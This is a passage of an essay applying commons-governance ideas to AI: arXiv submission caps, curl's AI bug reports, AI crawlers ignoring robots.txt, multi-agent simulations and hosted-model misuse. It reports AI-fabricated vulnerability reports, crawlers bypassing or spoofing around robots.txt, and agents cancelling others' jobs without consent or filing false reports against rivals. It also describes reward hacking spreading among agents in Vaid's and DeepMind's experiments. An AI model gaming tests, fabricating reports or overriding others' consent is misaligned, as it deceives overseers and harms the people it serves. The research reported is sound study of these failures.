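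October's submission total doesn't show that the cap failed. October tends to be busy, arXiv had announced record Octobers in earlier years, and nobody knows how many papers would have come in without the limit. The cap also applies only to people who would have sent three or more papers that month. If they are few, stopping all of them would barely change the total, though it might save moderators a good deal of work. Dietterich told the press that "a relatively small proportion of authors" send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so careful authors wait days or weeks. A better test would be whether waiting times and support tickets fall.

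The total may also stay high because co-authors can take turns submitting. Suppose 100 people use a preprint server, of whom 90 send one paper a month and ten send six, making 150 papers. A cap of two papers per person brings the total down to 110. But if each of the ten prolific authors finds two co-authors who weren't submitting anything, each group of three can send all six papers, and the total returns to 150. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do this. Avasthi (2026), who writes about open science, points out that arXiv's own guidance suggests it to co-authors, and that it works just as well for a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale. Maine's lobster zones had the same problem when they limited traps per person before they limited the number of people.

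But the one-year ban makes taking turns riskier. If a mill spreads its papers over ten names, one invented reference in a paper exposes everyone listed on it to the ban. So the cap and the ban work better together than either would alone, though the ban does little to deter mills that check their references.

Avasthi's larger complaint is about what the cap rations. How much science enters the public record each month, on this argument, now depends on how many hours volunteers can spare, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. The researchers who work fastest reach the limit first. So does a laboratory that has saved up three papers after two years of work, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. And since rejections count, a doubtful author will hold back a paper that might have been fine. (Avasthi says at the top of the post that it began as a rant to Claude,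 an AI model, which organised it into a draft.)

The description is accurate, but it applies to any system in which a person looks at each paper. If there are more papers than moderators can read, some have to wait. Without a cap on submissions, someone who sends one careful paper a year is delayed as much as someone who sends thirty. I would rather limit the people sending thirty. This assumes that moderators' hours are fixed, which Avasthi denies.

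Software could check whether a paper's statistics can be recomputed from its data and whether its figures match them. Papers that come with data, code and a record of how the authors used AI could go through faster. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools. Avasthi's point about whom the cap restricts is harder to answer. If a small share of authors causes the strain, a uniform limit also restricts people in fields such as economics, where the growth in papers has sped up only slightly.

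### Bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published enough about its workload to show a different version of the problem, in which most of the submissions are good.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project was receiving three or four security reports a week in September 2025, which seven experienced maintainers assessed. Most reports did not identify a real security problem, but each could still take anywhere from hours to several days to assess.

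By then, many vulnerability reports were AI fabrications. Stenberg (2026) examines one in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The supposedly faulty function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the sender made up the debugging session that was said to have recorded it. Stenberg added a form asking people to declare any AI use, which was mandatory. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Bans did little, because anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

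The curl project could change the reward. It had paid for reports of security flaws since April 2019, and it stopped on 31 January 2026, as daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. According to the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. To use invented numbers, if a bounty pays 500 and a made-up report has a one in a hundred chance of fooling the team, the report is worth 5 on average to its sender, who can produce another in a minute, while the team may lose an afternoon to each. Without the bounty, the sender earns nothing from a made-up report.

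The reports came back later in 2026, and this time they were mostly accurate. By late October about ten were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. That is around twenty times the rate a year earlier, and at that pace the project would receive as many reports in two months as it had in its first six years of paying for them. Even at three hours each, ten reports take 30 hours of work a day, or nearly four full-time jobs. According to the slides, AI finds bugs well but is poor at judging whether a bug is a security problem, and several people often run the same tools and report the same flaw.

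People kept advising the curl project to ignore AI-written reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replied that this would betray curl's users, because a real flaw is dangerous whoever or whatever found it. This is why a monthly limit like arXiv's would not suit security reports. An author whose third paper has to wait until next month loses a few weeks, but delaying a third security report leaves open a flaw that at least one stranger knows about.

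Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and it keeps only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the serious level. Anyone can now help assess those reports and write them up, but attackers can also read about a minor flaw before a fix exists. The project also cut the number of proposed code changes a contributor may have open at once to two, after a steep rise in AI-assisted proposals from people who did not always seem to understand them. That limit is a stint, and it applies whether or not the contributor uses AI.

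Maintainers invite some of the load. At the end of October a maintainer enrolled curl in a free scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, and on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, about as many reports as the team had handled in three months a year earlier. The service rated 44 of them low and one medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, was fairly relaxed about this, reasoning that other people with capable tools would have found and reported the same flaws separately. Many of the findings came with a suggested fix, which is rare, according to the slides.

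### How the cases answer the five questions

Hosts can keep people out without going to court. arXiv can refuse an author, and curl's maintainers can close a proposal. But if somebody has to read a submission before rejecting it, this takes up the time the host is trying to save. Quicker ways of refusing, such as endorsement requirements, monthly caps and limits on open proposals, depend on who is submitting and how much.

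Hosts can also see breaches, as long as the rule concerns something they can count, because every submission comes in under some name. It is much harder to establish whether AI wrote a submission, as curl's form showed, and the limits that have lasted at both places don't depend on knowing that.

The loss a violator faces varies more. A year's ban from arXiv should hurt a physicist, whose colleagues look there first, and the endorsement rule makes it harder to return under a new name. An anonymous account on a bug-reporting site is worth almost nothing. Even arXiv's ban deters only if somebody catches violations, and Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reports doubts that arXiv's staff can catch them across so many papers.

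The people who make the rules bear most of the harm if the rules fail, because they are the ones who lose their evenings. But the rules also burden others. A newcomer with no contacts to ask for an endorsement is in something like the position of the cottagers whom English juries excluded from the commons by limiting grazing rights.

A few bad papers do no lasting harm because readers can skip them and arXiv can remove them, so arXiv's rules need only keep the number manageable. curl has less room for error because a serious report could get lost among trivial ones, but a false report is harmless once someone has dismissed it. Neither case needs state rules. arXiv's limits are provider rules, which volunteers from the research community help apply, and curl's are ordinary community rules.

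### Where refused papers go

The weakness is that each host screens only its own submissions. An author whom arXiv turns away can try another, smaller server.

A host may even intend to send papers elsewhere. In November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking papers about AI models for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators, gain time to write a policy, and encourage "AI-oriented authors to find other ways of distributing their work". This is sensible for SocArXiv, but those other ways usually add to the work of moderators elsewhere.

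The extent of displacement is less clear. SocArXiv's pause came just after arXiv restricted computer science papers, which fits the idea that authors had moved from one to the other. But AI-written papers were increasing everywhere that autumn, which would explain the timing equally well. At the engineering server engrXiv, posted papers rose from about 640 in 2024 to nearly 1,200 in 2025. engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025) attributes this to the server's growing visibility and to AI-generated spam that took off around the middle of the year. The spam took off months before arXiv's first new rule, so the rule cannot have started it. The cap of October 2026 offers a better test of displacement, because anyone could check whether people who have used up their two places post a third paper elsewhere in the same month.

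Journals are another outlet, and they were already under strain. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) mentions one whose submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT launched. Likewise, a contributor who has two proposals open at curl can use the same AI tool on any of thousands of other open-source projects, many with a single maintainer.

Authors who move from arXiv to a server that few scientists follow get less attention for their papers. That probably holds back some of them, though not those who only need a link for a CV. Servers could also share lists of the people they have suspended, as port governments do with fishing vessels. They have a reason to, since they all draw on the same pool of volunteers, but a shared list would turn one moderator's mistake into a ban everywhere, so it would need a way to appeal.

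## AI companies' crawling of websites

arXiv's moderators and curl's maintainers can look at a submission and refuse it. A website's server answers a stream of requests from visitors its owner never sees. Many of these visitors are crawlers, programs that go from page to page and copy what they find. For about 30 years, owners limited crawlers mainly by asking them to stay out, and the big search companies mostly complied. AI companies have had less reason to.

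### A request in a text file

The Dutch software developer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, according to *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, an article by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools. A site's owner puts this plain text file at the top level of the site. Each group of lines in it names a crawler and the parts of the site that the crawler should leave alone. For example, `User-agent: GPTBot` followed by `Disallow: /` asks GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, to skip the whole site. An asterisk in place of the name addresses every crawler.

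A crawler that follows the custom requests this file first, finds the lines that apply to it and checks each address against them before requesting the page. Only the crawler does this checking, so if it skips the check, the server sends the disallowed page like any other. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, later made the file's format an official standard, but this gave website owners no way to enforce their rules.

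The custom held for search engines because both sides gained. Sites wanted search engines to copy their pages, since search results brought them visitors. Search companies needed owners to let them in, and there were so few of these companies that an owner could notice when one broke the custom and block it.

Whether a site gained from being crawled depended on how many visitors it got in return. Suppose, for illustration, that serving a page to a crawler costs a site 0.001 cents and each visitor brings in one cent of advertising revenue. If a search engine copies ten pages for every visitor it sends, the site spends 0.01 cents to earn one cent. At 1,000 pages per visitor, the site breaks even.

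TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) reports that early in the year Anthropic's crawler ClaudeBot copied 20,583 pages for every visitor it sent back. At the invented prices, the site would spend about 21 cents to earn one cent. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because visits from phone apps often carry no record of their source. But ClaudeBot's purpose is to collect training text, not to send readers to websites.

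### More visitors, fewer readers

AI companies also run page fetchers, which load a single page when a chatbot needs it to answer someone's question. That person may never visit the site. TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers and helps them charge for access, counted one AI visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025. By the last quarter, there was one for every 31, according to the trade publication Digiday. Between the second and fourth quarters, training crawls fell by about 15%, while visits from bots that retrieve pages for answers rose by about a third, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

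Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, found in June 2026 that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. That figure is much higher than TollBit's partly because it covers all bots, including search crawlers.

Petrillo and Müller's 2025 presentation, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, reports that bandwidth use at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had risen 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, say that demand has grown especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons.

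Crawlers cost more per page than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages, which are the ones most people read, in caching centres around the world. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which have to come from one of its two main data centres. Bots make 35% of Wikimedia's page views but account for 65% of its most expensive traffic. If the two percentages are comparable, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

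Some crawlers also visited the foundation's bug tracker and code-review pages, and some bypassed its limits on how fast they could make requests. Petrillo and Müller add that teams at a large company may each collect the same data without knowing that the others are doing so. Part of the load may therefore come from carelessness that a conversation could fix.

### How many crawlers ignore the file

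TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests to its publishers' sites bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% earlier. PPC Land reports that TollBit found about 15% of AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. The 13.26% and 15% figures can't be compared directly because the first is a share of requests and the second is a share of fetchers. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had barred it.

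Some of these visits reflect a disagreement about what robots.txt covers. OpenAI now warns in its documentation that the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page. The company removed its promise of compliance in December 2025. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, takes the same position on its fetcher, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all its bots obey it. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy.

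OpenAI's argument has some merit, since web browsers don't read robots.txt either. It is strongest when a person has asked for a particular page. When the chatbot chooses the pages and the person reads only its answer, the site pays to serve the request but gets no reader, which is what owners wrote the rule to prevent.

A more controlled study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), found milder results. Researchers varied the instructions on sites they controlled, from a request to slow down to a ban on every page, and recorded what each bot did. Bots obeyed less as the instructions got stricter. Crawlers that collect data for search-engine optimisation obeyed most, but to the researchers' surprise, AI assistants and AI search crawlers obeyed almost as much.

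Both methods depend on bots giving their real names. Digiday notes that many scrapers look exactly like human visitors, so counts of AI bots miss them. Violations can also be attributed to the wrong bot. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reviews earlier research that traced some apparent violations to spoofing, in which one bot uses another's name. TollBit sells a remedy for the problem it measures, although that doesn't make its counts wrong.

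*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 0.15% of roughly a billion requests from four companies' crawlers over 30 days were for robots.txt files. The sample covered more than 50 publisher properties, so this share amounts to as many as 1,000 requests per property per day, which is plenty because a crawler needs to read the file only occasionally. The figure does not show whether the crawlers then obeyed the files.

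### How much of the web has closed

Owners have responded by asking more crawlers to stay out. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an earlier audit of the sites behind widely used training collections, which found a rapid rise in restrictions during 2023 and 2024. For 2026, Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) surveyed 11,100 landing pages of top sites:

| What the site's robots.txt does | Share of sites |
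|---|---|
| Asks AI crawlers by name to stay out | 12.7% |
| Asks all bots to stay out | 27.2% |
| Explicitly allows AI crawlers | 1.8% |
| Takes no position on AI | 34.1% |
| No valid file | 24.2% |

Nearly 40% of these sites therefore exclude AI crawlers that obey the file. In a tracker run by the press standards body IPTC, about 38% of monitored sites disallow GPTBot (*AI preferences and opt-out signals*).

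Some website owners still allow AI crawlers. TechnologyChecker found that the number of rules explicitly allowing GPTBot tripled in a year, and that sites block training bots more than bots that answer questions, which might send them readers.

When crawlers can ignore a website's rules, companies that respect those rules lose text that other companies can still collect, much as herders who limited their grazing on an open pasture would leave the grass to newcomers.

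### Blocking and payment

*Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) recommends that servers refuse requests from page fetchers, most of which ignore robots.txt. But a small site that refuses bots by name cannot stop one that gives a false name. Cloudflare sees traffic to more than 20% of web domains, so it can more easily recognise a crawler by its behaviour.

In July 2026 Cloudflare sorted AI traffic into search, training and "agent", which includes page fetchers. Since 15 September it has blocked training and agent bots by default on pages with advertising, for domains new to its network. It still allows search bots. Crawlers that collect pages for both search and training, such as Googlebot, fall under the stricter rule, so customers who block training also block Googlebot unless they opt out. This puts pressure on Google to run separate crawlers, but until it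 does, site owners who block Googlebot risk losing their place in its search results.

A bot that abuses Cloudflare's signals loses its "verified" status across the whole network, which the company calls "a deterrent with teeth". This penalty is more like the fur seal treaty's closed ports than like robots.txt. It works on companies that crawl under their own names and need access to millions of sites, but not on scrapers posing as people, because they have no verified status to lose.

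Publishers can also charge AI companies. Cloudflare at first let sites bill for each crawl and now favours paying publishers when their content is used in an answer. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) describes a collective that licenses many publishers' work together, so that none has to negotiate alone. Wikimedia's text is free to reuse but, as Petrillo and Müller put it, "our infrastructure is not," so the foundation charges heavy users for a faster and more reliable supply.

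Some companies have sued over crawling. Lawsuits are not practical for open-source projects, which struggle under the same crawler traffic, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). EU law gives a written refusal more weight. A 2019 directive lets people copy works for data mining unless the rightholder opts out, and a machine-readable notice can serve as the opt-out, as Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) explains. Most of the largest American and European model companies have also signed a voluntary EU code that commits them to respect such notices.

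### An attempt to restore the custom

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal to the IETF, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, for a single robots.txt entry that would refuse AI training by every crawler. Website owners currently have to name each crawler and keep the list up to date. Anthropic is already adopting the entry, OpenAI has promised to do so within months, and Google plans to in 2027. Microsoft also supports it, but Meta has not committed.

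The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks it could become the usual method anyway because the companies behind it are so large. Cooper mainly criticizes it for covering training but not search, even though two of its supporters run almost the whole web search market. It also does not cover pages that chatbots fetch to answer questions, the part of the traffic that has been growing.

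AI companies can also get a website's text without crawling the site themselves, which is harder to prevent. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, told Digiday that AI companies had not promised to stop buying text from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free collection of copied web pages. A rule like the fur seal treaty's ban on uncertified skins would require AI companies to show where their training text came from.

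### Who gains and who loses

Large publishers have content to sell and lawyers to negotiate the sales, and network companies gain customers. AI companies that copied much of the web before it closed keep their copies, while later competitors have to pay or do without. Some firms crawl other sites while restricting crawlers on their own. Google's robots.txt excludes 41 AI crawlers from Google Maps but omits the control for Gemini, Google's own AI model (Rijo, 2026, *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt*).

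Blocking AI crawlers can also reduce a site's own traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, and data on human browsing also showed a drop. Publishers choose whether to block, so other differences between them may explain part of the drop, but the possible loss still matters to small sites that depend on their readers.

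Archives, journalists and academic researchers also use crawlers, and the digital rights group EFF has long defended scraping for that reason. Rules against all bots block these users along with the AI companies. In Zyte's survey, such rules are more than twice as common as rules that name AI crawlers, although many of them may be older than the present dispute. Of the sites IPTC monitors, 41.3% block Common Crawl's crawler, more than block any other, including OpenAI's. Site owners have a reason to block it because AI companies train on Common Crawl's collection, but researchers without their own crawlers also rely on that collection.

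Charging for crawling divides users in a similar way. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per page, copying ten million pages would cost $10,000, which an AI company could easily pay but a doctoral student could not. When Parliament enclosed the English commons, people who had used them without a formal right got nothing. Researchers and archives are in much the same position because they used the open web by custom and have no right to sell or trade. How much they have lost so far is unclear.

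### Custom, open access, provider rules

Robots.txt began as a custom that a few search companies followed because it benefited them. When companies that gained nothing from following it arrived, public pages came close to open access, much as the James Bay hunting lands had when outsiders moved in. Website owners still had the right to turn crawlers away, but most could not recognise them. Cloudflare and similar providers are now restoring exclusion through rules they set themselves.

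These rules have a weakness that one would expect from Ostrom's work. The owners who bear the load can choose their settings, but a network company writes the defaults, and it doesn't bear the loss when a default shuts out an archive. Wikimedia plans tiered access that would still favor people and uses that serve its mission. Its staff admit that crawlers' operators are hard to tell apart, so limits aimed at the worst crawlers can restrict everyone who reuses the content.

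How well the rules need to work depends on what the owner wants to protect. Imperfect blocking is enough to protect server capacity, because every crawler turned away reduces the bill and a few disguised ones do little harm. It is far from enough to keep text out of AI training, because a single scraper that gets through can sell the copy to everyone else, and then only a court or a regulator can act against the buyers.

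## AI agents drawing on a shared resource

An AI agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf over many steps, for example by running a batch of computing jobs or booking a trip. When many agents use the same budget, calendar or server, even if each follows its user's instructions, the group can end up with much less than it could have had, as in the hypothetical pasture example.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) began this research by introducing GovSim. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The fish remaining after each month's catch double, so the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. With the best model of the time, the shared resource lasted all twelve months in 53% of runs.

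### One agent each, or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving people whose requests compete. Either a single agent, the coordinator, handled everyone's requests, or each person had their own agent. The 77 scenarios fell into four settings:

- Researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and it is too small for all their jobs.
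- Programmers need their fixes tested and merged before a release, with only one or two machines to run the tests.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which can see them only by moving someone else's routine appointment.
- A group shares a food order with a spending cap, or splits the price of a booking.

The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another. Each clinic figure is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable result.

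| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Testing machines | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured individual requests, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did. When the agents sharing the token budget could not message one another, they reached 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

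Greed explains little of this. As the token-budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. In the group orders, the request was almost always sent to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent checked out before reading it.

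The problems needed different remedies. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 orders, while repeating the orders fixed 46%. Giving one lead agent the sole right to check out did no better than repeating the orders, but a lead agent did help with the token budget at every team size. With four or eight users, a lead that ranked jobs by value even did better than the coordinator.

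The coordinator sees everyone's requests at once, an advantage few real groups could reproduce. It is like a fishery's sole owner, who takes into account each boat's effect on the others. People with different employers are unlikely to send all their requests through one agent, so the checkout rule is probably the more useful finding.

A good group score can also hide harm to individuals. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs where this happened usually scored higher.

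### Without talk or rules

Other experiments did not let agents communicate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested four copies of a model, each managing one household's electricity and able to draw on a shared reserve that refilled over time. Each copy was told to keep its own household supplied. The agents preserved the reserve as long as total demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, agents from all three model families overdrew the reserve, and by the fifth to seventh round it had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest.

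The researchers also calculated that purely self-interested users would have kept the reserve going if they valued the next round's electricity at 95% of this round's. Restraint would have benefited each user, unlike in Gordon's open fishery, where a boat that holds back gains nothing. The agents therefore failed at planning ahead, which better models might fix without new rules.

Better planning would help large anonymous groups less. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies as computer programs, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever set-ups earned more. On a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four sharing a resource ended at 91% and groups of 64 at 15%.

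Group size matters in their game because one agent's overuse depletes the stock less in a larger group. Each agent takes either a restrained share or twice as much. Starting from a full stock, one agent that doubles its take lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four but by less than 1% in a group of 64, where it still gets its double share.

Agents can also leave a resource idle. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, agents chose between two servers. In one test with nine jobs remaining, the larger server could take six and the smaller one two. All nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents read that the larger server was working again and chose it, so six jobs finished when eight could have. Any one agent would have done better to switch, since it had a two-in-three chance of a place at the larger server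 and a certain place at the smaller one.

Giving each agent a different number, with no instruction about how to use it, spread out the requests and increased the number of jobs finished with two of the models. The lottery at Alanya solved a similar problem by sending each boat to a different site.

### Rules and penalties

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents on GovSim's lake write binding rules as short programs and vote on them. When there were enough fish for everyone, the group completed all twelve rounds with no agent starving in 75% of runs with rule-making and 52.5% without it, a difference that is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five, the group did so in 2.5% of runs with rule-making and none without it. Agents often proposed expelling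 a member, but almost always voted the proposal down when the ballot named the member.

Penalties worked better against an outsider. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, which studies the same kind of fishery, one greedy agent emptied the lake within two or three rounds despite social pressure. When a majority vote could return the offender's catch to the lake, groups did 2.7 to 4.3 times better. The software returned the fish at once, whereas a village would first have had to find them and take them back.

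If agents can punish one another, some will misuse the power. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated a social network, a chatbot market and a fishery in which half the agents tended to break the rules. Any agent could get another removed by reporting it. On the social network and in the chatbot market, rule-breakers filed false reports to get rid of competitors, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Some of these rule-breakers had learned bad behavior only from unrelated examples, such as insecure code. In the fishery, the same models mostly reported accurately, perhaps because removing an overfisher left more fish for them.

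The most dependable remedy gave each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of the agent's accurate reports, f is the number of false ones, and k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report lowers the score to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6, and the agent needs 18 accurate reports to get back to 2/3. Reports from agents with low scores count for less. This scoring method is a form of graduated sanction, and it ranked first or second in 11 of 12 tests.

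### Cheating that spreads

Peer restraint depends on how agents react when they see another agent break a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems that each included one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

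When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Agents may have read acceptance as permission, as Vaid argues, but the cheat also gave them working code for a test that honest code could not pass. If they copied partly because they had that code, deleting cheats from the record should work better than labelling them, but Vaid did not test this.

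Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. No label showed whether code had been accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. With warnings from honest agents, cheating was at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. The spread depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

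These results count against relying on peer restraint. In Ostrom's laboratory groups, complaints often got people who had broken an agreement to comply again. Among Vaid's agents, one honest warning sharply reduced cheating if it came before the check accepted the cheat, but 82% still cheated if it came afterwards.

Even if single agents rarely cheat, cheating can therefore be likely in a large team. If each agent has an independent 7% chance of cheating unprompted, a team of four has a 25% chance of at least one cheat at the start, and a team of 16 has a 69% chance. Other agents can then copy the cheating. An English manor could keep its commons running while fining a few overstockers every year, because the others did not learn how to overstock from those cases.

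But models differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Cheating has also spread without a planted cheater. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the grading system, and the trick spread through a shared library of successful solutions. Other agents objected, but according to Vaid they lacked the tools to stop it. The Next Web reports that 14% of the agents cheated overall (*100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). Vaid's figure of 94% is much higher, but it covers only agents that had seen an accepted cheat.

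Evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses one in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. They were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of the apparent contagion may just be agents with the same habits finding the same board.

### One platform or the open internet

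The answers to the five questions depend on whether one company hosts all the agents.

| Question | One platform hosts all the agents | Agents of many owners on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone keep newcomers out? | The platform can refuse an account | Single sites can try, but nobody can for the internet as a whole |
| Can anyone observe use and trace it? | The platform can log each action under an account | Often not, because an agent can pass for a person |
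| Can anyone make a violator lose something? | The owner can lose quota or the account | Little, if the owner can return under a new name |
| Do the rule-makers bear the harm? | Partly, because customers leave a service that fails them | No one makes rules for all the agents |
| How many breaches can the arrangement tolerate? | Many small overdrafts, but few cheats that others can copy | The same, but nobody can delete a bad example everywhere |

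A platform can therefore use provider rules, the simplest of which is a quota. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios, four researchers' agents want 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million. A quota of 25 million each would stop any one agent from emptying the budget. But it would also let one researcher's trivial jobs run while another's urgent ones waited, so the platform would need to rank jobs or let researchers trade their shares, as boat owners do under transferable fishing quotas.

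A platform should set quotas per owner, because if each agent may make 100 requests an hour, an owner who starts ten agents gets 1,000. The platform therefore has to know who owns each agent, and a payment record or a verified employer is better evidence of that than a name the agent gives itself.

Whether penalties deter anyone also depends on identification. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, points out that agents may keep no memory between sessions and face few social consequences for misbehaving. It therefore recommends rate limits, suspensions and bans, which restrict an agent even if it learns nothing from them. It also limits newcomers' influence, so that operators gain less by creating many false identities. A ban can still deter an agent's owner, who will remember it, if the platform can recognise the owner next time.

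The simulations support the platform's side of the table fairly well. The remedies that worked, such as blocking a checkout, returning a catch or discounting an unreliable report, mostly relied on software that the experimenters controlled, and a platform has the same control over its own service. But the tasks were small and artificial, and a platform's customers, unlike simulated users, may object to limits.

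The simulations are weaker evidence for treating the open internet as open access. They used closed groups, sometimes with one outsider, and none let new agents keep arriving to take whatever the others had left. The crawlers are better evidence, because they come from many owners and some ignore site operators' requests. Many encounters between strangers' agents may also happen only once, and in *CoopEval*, a test of cooperation, recent models consistently chose the selfish option in one-off dilemmas.

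The results for Opus 5.5 suggest that a developer can train its own agents to hold back. That restraint would benefit everyone on a platform that admits only such agents, but on the open internet it would leave more of the resource for agents whose owners had not asked them to hold back.

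## Misuse of AI models run on the provider's servers

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can log what its customers do and shut them out, just as a platform that hosts other people's agents can. Every request to Claude, Anthropic's model, or ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, goes to the company's computers. The company can read the request, decline to answer it and close the account. A hosted model is private property in Feeny and colleagues' sense because its owner can exclude people and regulate use.

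Misuse happens anyway. A criminal's request often looks like an engineer's, and most of the damage falls on people other than the provider.

### The provider's controls

The first control is checking who holds the account. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic asks for a government ID and a live selfie before it unlocks certain features. Security professionals who pass further checks can join Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which blocks less of their work. Identity checks are easiest with a few large customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use, contrasts the large, identifiable companies that rent computers to train a model with the large number of small requests, many of them from software, that a finished model receives.

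The next rules govern use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says it worries that a copy could lack safeguards, but the rule against distillation also protects its business, much as English juries wrote grazing rules that suited the jurors.

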